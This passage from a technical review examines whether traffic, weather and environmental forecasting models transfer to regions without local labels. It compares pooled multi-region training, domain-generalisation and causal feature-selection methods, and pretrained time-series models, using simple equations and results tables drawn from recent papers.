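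GenCast, the later model by Su and colleagues, still hides areas but adds more information about each location. A language model writes a description of the location from its coordinates, nearby roads and places of interest, and another language model turns the text into numbers. GenCast also uses the past 12 hours of weather on a 9 km grid. Each grid cell covers many roads, so the weather data can help distinguish a wet morning from a dry one but are little help in telling neighbouring roads apart.

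The physical part of GenCast comes from an equation for the conservation of cars:

change in density over time + change in flow along the road = 0

If 30 cars a minute enter a stretch of road and 25 leave, the stretch gains five cars a minute. Traffic datasets rarely include density, so Su and colleagues rewrite the equation for this balance in terms of speed and penalise forecasts that violate it. The penalty needs no labels, but during training their model, GenCast, applies it only to the monitored area, with some locations hidden.

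The equation also requires a rate of change along the road, but sensors stand at separate points. GenCast uses numbers computed from each location's description as a continuous substitute for its position. Nearby places can have very different descriptions, so the penalty probably enforces conservation only loosely.

Su and colleagues report that GenCast reduced error by up to 3.1% and raised R² by up to 125.6%. Since R² cannot exceed 1, the 125.6% gain must have been over a competing method with an R² below 0.45, which means that method's forecasts explained less than half of the variation in traffic.

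## Does training on more regions work better than special methods?

Pooled training on more regions is the simplest alternative to feature matching, adversarial training or region descriptors. Benchmarks of domain-generalisation algorithms also use pooled training as their baseline. Adding regions usually improves accuracy in unseen ones, though each further region tends to help less. Few studies compare this gain with the gain from a special method on the same data.

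### Two ways breadth can help

A larger set of source regions is more likely to contain one that resembles the target. Suppose one region in five behaves like the target. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen source regions does so is

1 − 0.8^k

which is 20% for one region, 49% for three, 74% for six and 93% for twelve. The model also needs an input that shows which source region the target resembles, such as a region descriptor or recent observations. Without one, it can only forecast a blend of them all.

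Breadth also averages out features that work in only one place. Suppose the effect of rain on taxi demand varies between cities with variance τ². A pooled linear model trained on k equally large cities learns roughly their average effect. Its expected squared distance from the effect in a new city is

τ² × (1 + 1/k)

This is 2τ² for one city, 1.33τ² for three, 1.17τ² for six and 1.08τ² for twelve. It never falls below τ², because data from other cities cannot show how the new city differs from the average.

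Both calculations treat the source and target regions as random draws from the same pool. If every source region is temperate and the target is tropical, adding more temperate regions may not help.

### Rainfall maps from up to twelve areas

*RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested training on more regions for rainfall downscaling, which turns a coarse weather map into a detailed one. Its models take weather on a grid of about 25 km, along with elevation and a land map, and estimate rainfall on a grid of about 10 km. The rain falls in the same hour as the input weather, so this is not forecasting, but it raises the same difficulty because a model learns how inputs lead to outcomes in some regions and then has to work in others without labels from them. The models also receive no recent satellite measurements of rainfall from the target region to correct their estimates.

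The smallest training set covers western North America. The second has three areas in North America and Europe, the third adds two in eastern Asia and one in eastern Australia, and the fourth has twelve areas. The six test areas are Cape Horn, the Amazon Basin, West Africa, the Horn of Africa, the Tibetan Plateau and Melanesia. Training used data from 2001 to 2020, and testing used data from 2021 and 2022.

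Harder and colleagues compared three networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model each produce several possible rain maps, while a ResNet produces one. The score measures how far the possible maps are from the observed rain, and for a single map it equals the mean absolute error. The table gives the average score over the six test areas, in millimetres per hour.

| Training data | GAN | Diffusion | ResNet |
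|---|---|---|---|
| 1 area | 0.126 | 0.121 | Failed in one area |
| 3 areas | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| 6 areas | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| 12 areas | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| The target area itself | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 1 area, with quantile mapping | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.124 |

Most of the GAN's improvement came when the areas in Asia and Australia were added to the training data. Its error fell most on the Tibetan Plateau (by 25%) and in Melanesia (by 11%), the two test areas closest to the new ones. That fits the idea that training on a similar region helps, but the diffusion model's error in Melanesia did not fall.

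When trained on twelve areas, the GAN and the ResNet did slightly better on average than when trained on the target area itself. The diffusion model did slightly worse, and on the Tibetan Plateau its error was 17% higher than with local training.

Training on more regions helped most by preventing very large errors. The ResNet trained on North America alone had an error of 0.308 in West Africa, almost four times its error with local training. On the Tibetan Plateau, its average error was above 18,000 millimetres per hour. When it was trained on three areas, its errors were 0.080 in West Africa and 0.034 on the Tibetan Plateau.

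The other gains are small when measured against a map that shows no rain anywhere. Because that map misses all the rain that falls, its error equals the area's average rainfall, or about 0.123 across the six areas. The GAN did slightly worse than the no-rain map with one or three training areas, and about 10% better with twelve. Harder and colleagues instead measure improvement against simple interpolation of the coarse rainfall, which has an error of 0.177 and does worse than the no-rain map in all six areas.

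Harder and colleagues also tried a special method, quantile mapping, which needs past inputs from the target area but no labels. It replaces each rainfall input with the value of the same rank in the training area. If an hour's rainfall in Tibet is higher than in 95% of hours there, the model receives the amount that is higher than in 95% of hours in western North America. This fixed the ResNet's failures, but all three networks then scored about the same as the no-rain map and did worse on average than with plain training on twelve areas. Harder and colleagues call these results preliminary, and report quantile mapping only for models trained on one area.

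### Equal amounts of data from more places

The larger training sets in *RainShift* contain more data as well as more variety. *From Regional to Global* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the two. It trains a network to imitate a slow simulator of how winds carry gases. For each satellite measurement of methane, the network maps the places whose emissions could have affected it. The simulator supplies the labels, so this is not forecasting either.

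The table gives the mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁷, for each test region.

| Training data | Examples | South America | East Asia | South Asia | North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test region only | 4,542–7,811 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| All four regions, small sample | 7,302 | 9 | 11 | 22 | 5 |
| All four regions, large sample | 26,449 | 8 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| The three other regions | 6,065–6,849 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 7 |
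| Best single other region | 6,920–7,811 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 6 |
| Worst single other region | 4,542–7,263 | 53 | 21 | 31 | 24 |

Spreading the sample over four regions while keeping its size about the same reduced accuracy only slightly. Using 3.6 times as much data from those regions lowered the error by only 1 unit in each region.

Leaving the test region out of training mattered more. Compared with the small four-region model, the error rose by 33% to 40% in three regions, while the overlap between the predicted and simulated maps fell by at most two percentage points. *From Regional to Global* describes the loss as generally slight, which is true of the overlap but not of the error.

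Training on three other regions gave about the same squared error as training on the best single region, and a much lower error than training on the worst. Without labels from the target region, nobody can be sure which single region will be best, and training on all three avoids having to choose.

South Asia was the exception, where the model did slightly better when trained without South Asian data. That region supplied the fewest examples, and its winds resemble East Asia's. The leave-one-region-out experiments are preliminary and include no statistical tests, so the difference may be due to chance.

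### Special methods on the same data

Special methods can also work together with training on more regions. *Damba-ST* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a special method on the data used to train OpenCity, an existing traffic model. The data contain about 151 million training observations from several cities. Like CROSS-Net, Damba-ST separates shared features from those specific to each source. It also learns a summary of each dataset and passes information between these summaries.

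On six datasets absent from training, Damba-ST had a lower mean absolute error than OpenCity on four and a higher one on two. Its error ranged from 11% lower, on one set of Californian traffic records, to 7% higher, on Chicago taxis, and averaged about 3% lower. The two models use different kinds of network, which may explain part of the difference. An and colleagues therefore replaced Damba-ST's special layers with ordinary ones, which amounts to pooled training. This raised the error more than removing any other component did, though they tested it on only one dataset.

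A new model's lead may also come mostly from its data. In *UrbanFM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than a billion readings from over 100 cities and report strong forecasts for cities absent from training. But they changed the data, how they divided it into units and the network all at once. When Wei and colleagues later compared UrbanFM, OpenCity and their own TopoST using the same source datasets, UrbanFM's advantage over OpenCity was only about 2%. TopoST's average error was 9% lower than UrbanFM's and 11% lower than OpenCity's, so a model's design can still matter when the data are equal.

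### Adapting to a region without training on it

Large pretrained time-series models train on a much wider range of data, including electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, and need only recent observations from the target region.

Such models can adapt to the history they receive, although their parameters stay fixed. In the earlier offset example, the best correction depended on the unknown offset, but a model trained on many regions can learn how large such offsets usually are. If offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 trips, the best rule on average is to correct by half the estimated offset after nine observations and by four fifths after 36. A network can learn that rule once and apply it to any new history. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* mentions theory from outside time series that describes such adaptation as implicit Bayesian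 inference.

Like a small set of labels, the history helps only if it covers the conditions that matter, such as rain.

In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) tested Chronos-2 zero-shot on ten transport datasets, with the previous week of observations as input. For bike trips in New York, its mean absolute error was 1.57, compared with 1.73 for a historical average and 1.74 for the best specialised network, which had been trained on the New York data.

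Chronos-2 did worse on traffic speeds in Los Angeles. Its forecasts an hour ahead were off by 4.7 miles per hour on average, compared with 3.6 for a specialised neural network and 4.2 for the historical average. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that complex interactions between roads may explain the errors, and that a map of the road network could help.

### Do links between places transfer?

A traffic model can use links between sensors, since a jam at one sensor often reaches the next one upstream a few minutes later. Zhong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Factorize and Adapt* that such links transfer poorly. Daily cycles and trends look similar in many places, but the connections between sensors depend on the local road network. A model that learns fixed links from its source networks may apply them where they do not hold, which is a form of negative transfer.

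Their model, FactoST-v2, therefore treats every sensor as a separate series during pretraining, and learns the links between sensors only if it later trains on the target. The table gives the mean absolute error, in vehicles per five minutes, on two Californian road networks that were not in the pretraining data of any of these four models. Each model received one hour of readings and forecast the next hour.

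| Model | Links between places in pretraining | Training observations | PEMS03 | PEMS07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniST | Yes | About 100 million | 101.9 | 104.9 |
| OpenCity | Yes | 151 million | 30.4 | 45.2 |
| TimesFM | No | About 100 billion | 29.7 | 42.1 |
| FactoST-v2 | No | About 11 billion | 25.7 | 37.9 |

The models that ignored space did better, but the table is weak evidence for the explanation. TimesFM was trained on more than 600 times as much data as OpenCity and beat it by only 2% and 7%. UniST may have scored poorly because it is designed for map grids, which is why An and colleagues left it out of their tests on sensor networks. A better test would be to train one network on the same data with and without spatial links, but Zhong and colleagues do not report one.

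Other work supports using spatial information. *A Multi-Resolution Multi-Domain Pre-Training Framework for Universal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) finds that time-series models generally do worse than spatial ones in its own zero-shot tests. *GAS-PFN* (2026) treats the lack of road-network structure in models such as TimesFM as a gap and builds that structure into pretraining. TopoST also uses each network's layout, but adjusts its calculations to each location's position in the network. Fixed links between locations may therefore be a greater problem than spatial information in general.

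### A small model with a long history

VaryST, the traffic model that describes each sensor from its own record, suggests that a long history can make up for a narrow training set. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, trained it from scratch on one Californian road network at a time and then applied it to three others. For each sensor it works as follows:

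1. Divide the past week, or 2,016 five-minute readings, into blocks of three hours, and summarise them as a list of numbers.
2. Find the 64 other sensors in the target network with the most similar summaries.
3. Forecast the next hour from these summaries, the sensor's last hour and an average over the whole network.

VaryST chooses related sensors from the target network's own observations instead of carrying over fixed links from the source network. It uses the target's road map to record how far away those sensors are.

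Across the twelve pairs of source and target networks, VaryST's mean absolute error was on average about 6% higher than when it was trained on the target itself, and at most 10% higher. The error of STD-PLM, the only rival in this test, rose by 55% to 100%. STD-PLM is built on a pretrained language model. Guo and colleagues do not compare VaryST's transfer with that of a pretrained time-series model or a simple network given the same week of readings.

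Results from different papers suggest that the length of the history matters a great deal. All figures below are mean absolute errors for the next hour on the PEMS04 network.

| Model | History per forecast | Training on PEMS04 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1 hour | None | 35.0 |
| FactoST-v2 | 1 hour | None | 33.1 |
| FactoST-v2 | 1 hour | Full training set | 20.6 |
| Chronos-2 | 1 week | None | 18.8 |
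| VaryST, trained on another network | 1 week | None | 18.2–18.8 |
| VaryST | 1 week | Full training set | 17.6 |

An hour of readings from before dawn does not show how busy the morning rush will be. A model can learn that from target labels or infer it from the previous week's readings. This would explain why FactoST-v2 improved so much after training on the target, while VaryST had little left to gain. The papers tested under different conditions, so small differences in the table mean little, but those conditions probably don't explain the gap between 33 and 19. FactoST-v2 accepts up to 2,048 readings, so a test with a week of history would be easy to run. It would also show whether spatial links still help when the history is long.

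In VaryST, a longer input history helped less when the model was trained and tested on the same network. Extending the input from three hours to a week cut the error by 9% on PEMS03 and 13% on PEMS08. Local training had already taught the model the usual daily pattern.

A week of readings from every sensor is also enough to fine-tune a model, so a fair comparison would give both approaches the same week. Guo and colleagues did not do this in the few-shot tests of VaryST. They fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the target's training examples, but spread them over the whole training period. For PEMS04 that period is about five weeks, much longer than a newly monitored city could supply.

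### Volume, variety, design and overlap

In most comparisons, the pretrained models differ in architecture as well as in the amount and variety of their training data. The training data may also include the test region. In the zero-shot tests by Zhong and colleagues, OpenCity had been pretrained on four of the six traffic networks, and Moirai, another time-series model, on five. Zhong and colleagues mark these cases and leave them out of the ranking. Pretraining on a network did not guarantee a good forecast, since OpenCity was still less accurate than TimesFM on two of its four.

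VaryST is trained from scratch on a known network, which avoids hidden overlap between training and test data. But all four networks record Californian traffic at five-minute intervals, so the test is much weaker evidence of how well the model would transfer to another country or another kind of sensor.

To separate these influences, an experiment could draw the same number of examples from one, three, six and twelve regions, train the same network with and without a special method, and test every version in regions absent from all the training data. *From Regional to Global* comes closest to this design, but has only four regions. Its results suggest that training on a few varied regions works better than training on a large sample from one badly chosen region. Because it tests no special method, it cannot show whether one would still help once the training data are broad.

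## When do region-independent features help?

Making a forecaster region-independent usually means removing inputs whose effects vary by region. This helps the forecaster generalise, but also discards information. A small linear model shows whether the benefit outweighs the loss.

### The half-strength rule

Suppose the outcome in every region follows

y = x + s × r + noise

The input x has the same effect everywhere, while the effect s of the input r depends on the region. Let x, r and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let s be 1 in the source region. With plenty of source data, a model that takes both inputs learns to forecast x + r, and a model that takes only x learns to forecast x. In a target region where s = t, their expected squared errors are

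both inputs: (1 − t)² + 1

x only: t² + 1

Dropping the unstable input r helps only if t² is smaller than (1 − t)², which requires t to be below ½. This means r must have lost more than half its strength.

| Effect of r in the target region (t) | Error with both inputs | Error with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

In city A, rain adds 3 trips per cell. By this rule, a model trained there should ignore rain only in cities where it adds fewer than 1.5 trips, assuming that it rains equally often. However, keeping an input whose effect reverses raises the error from 2 to 5, while dropping a stable one raises it only from 1 to 2. Someone who needs to avoid large errors might therefore drop r even if a reversal is unlikely.

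The threshold stays at ½ if x and r are correlated, provided the correlation ρ is the same in both regions. What changes is how much the choice matters. The error with both inputs minus the error with x only becomes

(1 − ρ²) × (1 − 2t)

because x partly stands in for r. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference shrinks to 36% of its size without correlation. In data with many overlapping inputs, dropping one of them may therefore change little either way.

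Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated a version of this model with several unstable inputs. The model with all inputs did better when the unstable inputs' effects stayed the same, and the model with x alone did better when those effects reversed. They tested no values in between, where the break-even point lies. Kostin and colleagues likewise find that causal knowledge helps most when regions differ greatly.

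### Benchmarks of special methods

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain-generalisation methods for image recognition on a benchmark called DomainBed. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), no method, including IRM, systematically outperformed pooled training. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues stress that pooled training did this well under a rigorous evaluation protocol, but they report that their own method performs favourably on the same benchmark. DomainBed is therefore evidence that the methods of 2020 were unreliable, but it does not rule out better ones.

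Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found much the same for tabular data. They compared 19 methods, including DANN, IRM and a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, mostly about people's health, income and education. None consistently outperformed the baselines of ordinary neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.

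Three of the tasks hold out geographic regions. In these, models predict whether a person voted, whether a household received food stamps, and whether a worker earned at least $56,000. The accuracy of a well-tuned baseline fell by only 2.6, 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points in the unseen regions, so a special method had little accuracy to recover. By comparison, a model that predicts whether students answer correctly lost 34 points in new schools. The three regional tasks are therefore weak evidence about cases like the rivers of the arid Southwest, where most of the forecaster's skill disappeared.

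### Do causes make better inputs?

Nastl and Hardt tested inputs instead of methods. The causes of an outcome seem good candidates for stable inputs, as in the IRM example, where only the rule based on the cause held in every region. Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs of 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking count as causes. Obesity and diet are "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change them. High blood pressure is "anti-causal", meaning a consequence of the disease.

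They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of inputs. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the source domains, which avoids using target labels for tuning. The main results were:

- Models with all the inputs were the most accurate in both the source and target domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the target domain on all five tasks that had such inputs.
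- IRM and four other causal methods never improved on ordinary models given the arguably causal inputs, in the eight tasks with enough source domains to run them.

This result is partly due to how little information the causal sets contain. For two tasks about intensive care, Nastl and Hardt confidently classified only 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal. On seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome. The larger, arguably causal sets give a fairer comparison. On 15 tasks, models using these sets lost about as much accuracy between domains as models using all inputs.

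Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. None did significantly better than using all the inputs, except in the task about students' answers, where every set that did so left out the skill being tested, such as rounding numbers. That skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so selecting only causes would not have produced these sets. The 500 draws could cover nearly every possible set for a task with seven inputs, but almost none for a task with 54.

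A simple explanation may be covariate shift, in which the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions and each kind leads to the same outcomes everywhere. The best classifier for one domain is then also the best for the others, and every informative input is worth keeping.

### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the experiment did not compare stable inputs with unstable ones. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between domains, for three datasets where the causal inputs had done especially badly. Many of the causal inputs, including place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many of the discarded inputs it hardly changed. Using all the inputs therefore added stable information that the causal sets lacked.

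They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misidentified the causes or lacked data on other factors that affect both these inputs and the outcome. A third possibility is that the other causes are distributed differently, which can change the relation between any one cause and the outcome. The plots treat each input separately, but the theory implies stability only for all the causes taken together.

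The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt show that choosing inputs by expert judgement about causes reduced accuracy on these tasks. They also accept that causal effects vary, noting that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California. Machlanski and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reduced accuracy, but they examine only three of the 16 datasets, and their one new experiment is simulated. They do not present a real dataset on which a stable subset of inputs predicts better than the full set. Measuring how much an input's relation to the outcome has changed requires labels from the target region, so someone forecasting for a new region could not use their diagnosis.

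### When region information stands in for a hidden factor

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *When Shift Happens*: unmeasured factors affect both the inputs and the outcome. In an invented example, one city averages 2 bus departures and 12 taxi trips per cell in each half-hour. Another averages 12 departures and 2 trips because its public transport is better. Within each city, every extra departure goes with one extra taxi trip, since both are higher where there are more people. If departures have a standard deviation of 1 across cells within each city, a straight line fitted to both cities together falls by about 0.92 trips per extra departure, so its slope has the wrong sign for both cities.

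A model can learn the correct rise within each city if it also takes the city's average number of departures as input. A method that removes traces of the region would discard that average because it reveals the city. In a simulation with the same reversed pattern, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM also learned the wrong sign. Adding summaries of each region's inputs corrected the sign, and adding an input related to the hidden factor improved the forecasts further.

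*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, repeats the comparison using Nastl and Hardt's categories. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the target domains. Group DRO trains the model to reduce error on the worst-performing group in the source data, and VREx penalises differences in error between source domains.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
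|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree ensemble | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method again did better with all inputs than with only the causal ones. Three of the five, however, did up to 1.2 points better with the arguably causal inputs than with all inputs. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they count against the claim that more inputs always help. With all inputs, IRM was 8 points less accurate than an ordinary network.

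### Fog at four airports

In weather and traffic forecasting, which the tabular tasks above don't cover, physics or geometry can suggest inputs that mean the same thing everywhere. In *Geographic Transferability of Machine Learning Models for Short-Term Airport Fog Forecasting*, Cerda Castillo (2025) trained a model called FOG-Net on hourly records from Santiago, Chile, and used it unchanged at three other airports. FOG-Net is an ensemble of decision trees that forecasts whether visibility will be below 1 km two hours later. Its 19 inputs include recent visibility, humidity, wind and the angle of the sun, but not latitude or longitude.

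The table compares FOG-Net with two baselines by area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The first, persistence, predicts fog if there is fog now. The second, logistic regression, is a simple statistical model with five inputs, also trained in Santiago.

| Airport | Persistence | Logistic regression | FOG-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago (later years) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Puerto Montt | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
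| San Francisco | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| London | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

FOG-Net learned something in Santiago that also holds in London, but leaving out the coordinates cannot be the reason. All the training data came from one airport, so latitude and longitude would have been the same in every example, and decision trees cannot split on a constant. Testing the effect of leaving out coordinates would require training data from several airports.

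Some of the remaining inputs also change their meaning between regions. Day 180 is in winter in Santiago and summer in London, yet the day of the year had the second-largest influence on the forecasts at both northern airports. Replacing it with the number of days since midwinter might improve those forecasts and would be easy to test. Another input compares the temperature at the ground with the temperature where air pressure is 950 hPa. The two levels are about 10 hPa apart at Santiago, which is 474 metres above sea level, and about 60 hPa apart at an airport near the coast.

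The persistence baseline gives only a yes or a no, which limits its score. Ranking hours by current visibility would make fuller use of the same measurement. FOG-Net differs from the logistic regression baseline in both its inputs and its type of model, so either could explain its lead. Cerda Castillo did not train a model at each target airport, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by using Santiago's data instead. FOG-Net also needs the target airport's current visibility, which was its most influential input at all four airports.

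A good ranking does not guarantee useful warnings. At a warning threshold of 50% probability, FOG-Net caught only 12% of the fog in London and 22% in Puerto Montt, compared with 67% in Santiago. Cerda Castillo recommends setting a new threshold from one to three months of local records, which requires target labels. Cerda Castillo also reports a Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between warnings and fog, of 0.67 for London. That figure cannot be right. All of the London warnings were correct, so the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the share of fog caught, or about 0.35. In San Francisco, fog occurred in about one hour in 3,000, or roughly three hours a year, so the high score there probably rests on very few events.

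### Stream temperatures from one watershed

GREAT tries to learn region-independent patterns by distorting its training data. Luo and colleagues trained it on 26 years of stream temperatures from the Lower Delaware watershed, plus a few measurements from one or more reference watersheds. Small networks distort the source inputs and the forecaster's memory, and training alternates between two steps:

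1. Fit the forecaster to both the original and the distorted source data, using the same temperatures as labels.
2. Measure its error on the reference labels, then change the distortions so that this error would have been lower.

A penalty keeps the distortions mild enough for another network to reconstruct the original data. The table gives the root mean squared error in unseen watersheds, presumably in degrees Celsius. DANN used the same source and reference data, and aligned the source features with those of the reference watersheds.

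| Reference data | GREAT | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| One watershed, about 100 labels | 3.83 | 4.64 |
| One watershed, about 1 label | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Four watersheds, about 100 labels each | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Four watersheds, about 1 label each | 4.16 | 4.61 |

An LSTM trained on the Lower Delaware alone had an error of 6.25. Luo and colleagues do not report an LSTM trained on the source and reference labels together, but with only about one reference label, it would be almost the same as the LSTM they tested. The large difference between 3.90 and 6.25 is therefore close to a fair comparison with pooled training. DANN also did much better than the LSTM, even though it never aligned its features with those of the test watersheds.

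Most of GREAT's advantage probably comes from the distortions rather than the labels that guide them. Cutting the reference labels from 100 to 1 barely affected GREAT, and Luo and colleagues found that removing the distortions raised the error more than removing any other component. DANN relied almost entirely on air temperature, while GREAT also used stream attributes such as width and depth. DANN may have suppressed these attributes because they reveal which watershed a stream is in, although they also affect how quickly the water warms.

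The test of GREAT is some of the better evidence for region-independent features, but it has limits. All six watersheds belong to the Delaware River system, so the test covers a small area. The LSTM's results had a standard deviation of 1.0, which suggests that ordinary safeguards against overfitting might have helped it too. The test also lacks a simple seasonal baseline, such as the Lower Delaware's average temperature on each day of the year. Using four reference watersheds instead of one made GREAT slightly worse, which is surprising if it learns patterns common to all of them.

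### Vehicle trips in three cities

*TransferTraj* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of vehicle journeys that can transfer to a new city without retraining. The model describes each GPS point by its position relative to the start of the journey and by the roads and places within 100 metres. It then passes the point to small networks that specialise in different surroundings. It needs a map of the new city and the observed part of each journey, but no training journeys from that city.

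One task is to predict where a journey ends when its last five points are missing. The table shows the mean absolute error in metres, averaged over all six transfers among Chengdu, Xi'an and Porto. START is an earlier model that converts journeys into general-purpose features.

| Model | No training in the target city | Fine-tuned on 5,000 target journeys | Fully trained in the target city |
|---|---|---|---|
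| TransferTraj | 220 | 170 | 150 |
| START | 1,400 | 256 | 203 |

Wei, Lin and colleagues report that TransferTraj improves on START by 84% without target training, but most of that gap arises because START does badly in any city without full training. When they kept START's features fixed and trained only its final layers, its error was 1,112 metres even in its home city of Chengdu. It is fairer to compare the models after fine-tuning, when TransferTraj's lead was 34%. Its lead was 26% when both models had full local training, so its design seems to have helped somewhat with transfer.

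Without labels from the target city, TransferTraj's error was still 47% higher than with full local training, averaged over the six transfers. Fine-tuning on 5,000 journeys from the target city closed about 70% of the gap, although the cities' full datasets contain between 140,000 and 323,000 journeys.

The results are less favourable for predicting travel time from only the start, destination and departure time. TransferTraj's average error rose 48%, from 1.95 minutes with local training to 2.89 without it. The error of DOT, the best earlier method, rose 29%, from 2.49 to 3.22. TransferTraj was still more accurate, but its lead fell from 22% to 10%, so it did not transfer between cities better than DOT on this task. Travel times depend on local congestion, which a description of nearby roads may not capture.

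Wei, Lin and colleagues removed individual components only in tests within Chengdu, so it is unknown which ones help in a new city. The relative positions still depend partly on the region because they are in degrees, and a degree of longitude is about 96 km in Chengdu but 84 km in Porto. Converting the positions to metres would remove that difference.

### Conditions for dropping or keeping an input

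The number of source regions changes the half-strength rule. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for pooled training, that the effect s varies between regions with variance τ², here around an average of m. After pooled training on k equally large regions, the expected squared errors in a new region are

both inputs: 1 + τ² × (1 + 1/k)

x only: 1 + τ² + m²

Dropping r improves forecasts on average only if m² is smaller than τ²/k, which for m = 0.5 and τ = 1 means fewer than four source regions. Pooled training on many regions already reduces the weight of an unreliable input, which may be one reason why special methods rarely beat it in benchmarks. The condition on m² assumes that the target region is a typical draw from the same pool as the source regions. In a region where the effect of r reverses, the model with x alone still does better.

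The clearest gains came when models trained on a single region and used features that keep the same meaning elsewhere. GREAT trained on one well-measured watershed and used physical attributes of the streams. TransferTraj trained on one city and used positions relative to the start of each journey. FOG-Net also transferred well from one airport, but its tests do not show that region-independent features were the reason. CROSS-Net's results do not show whether such features helped either, because the models it was compared with received different inputs.

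Region-independent features did not help on tabular tasks where accuracy fell little between regions, or where the discarded inputs were stable. They are also a poor choice when an input that reveals the region stands in for a hidden local factor. Matching features across regions can cause errors if the usual level of the outcome differs from region to region. Stability alone does not make an input useful, because an input with no effect in any region is perfectly stable. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about images, and proposes checking whether changing or removing a feature affects the predictions in every domain.

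A forecaster with several source regions can check whether an uncertain input helps before collecting any target labels, by running the leave-one-region-out test with and without it. If the input helps in nearly all the left-out regions, it is probably worth keeping, unless there is a specific reason to expect its effect to shrink by more than half in the target region.
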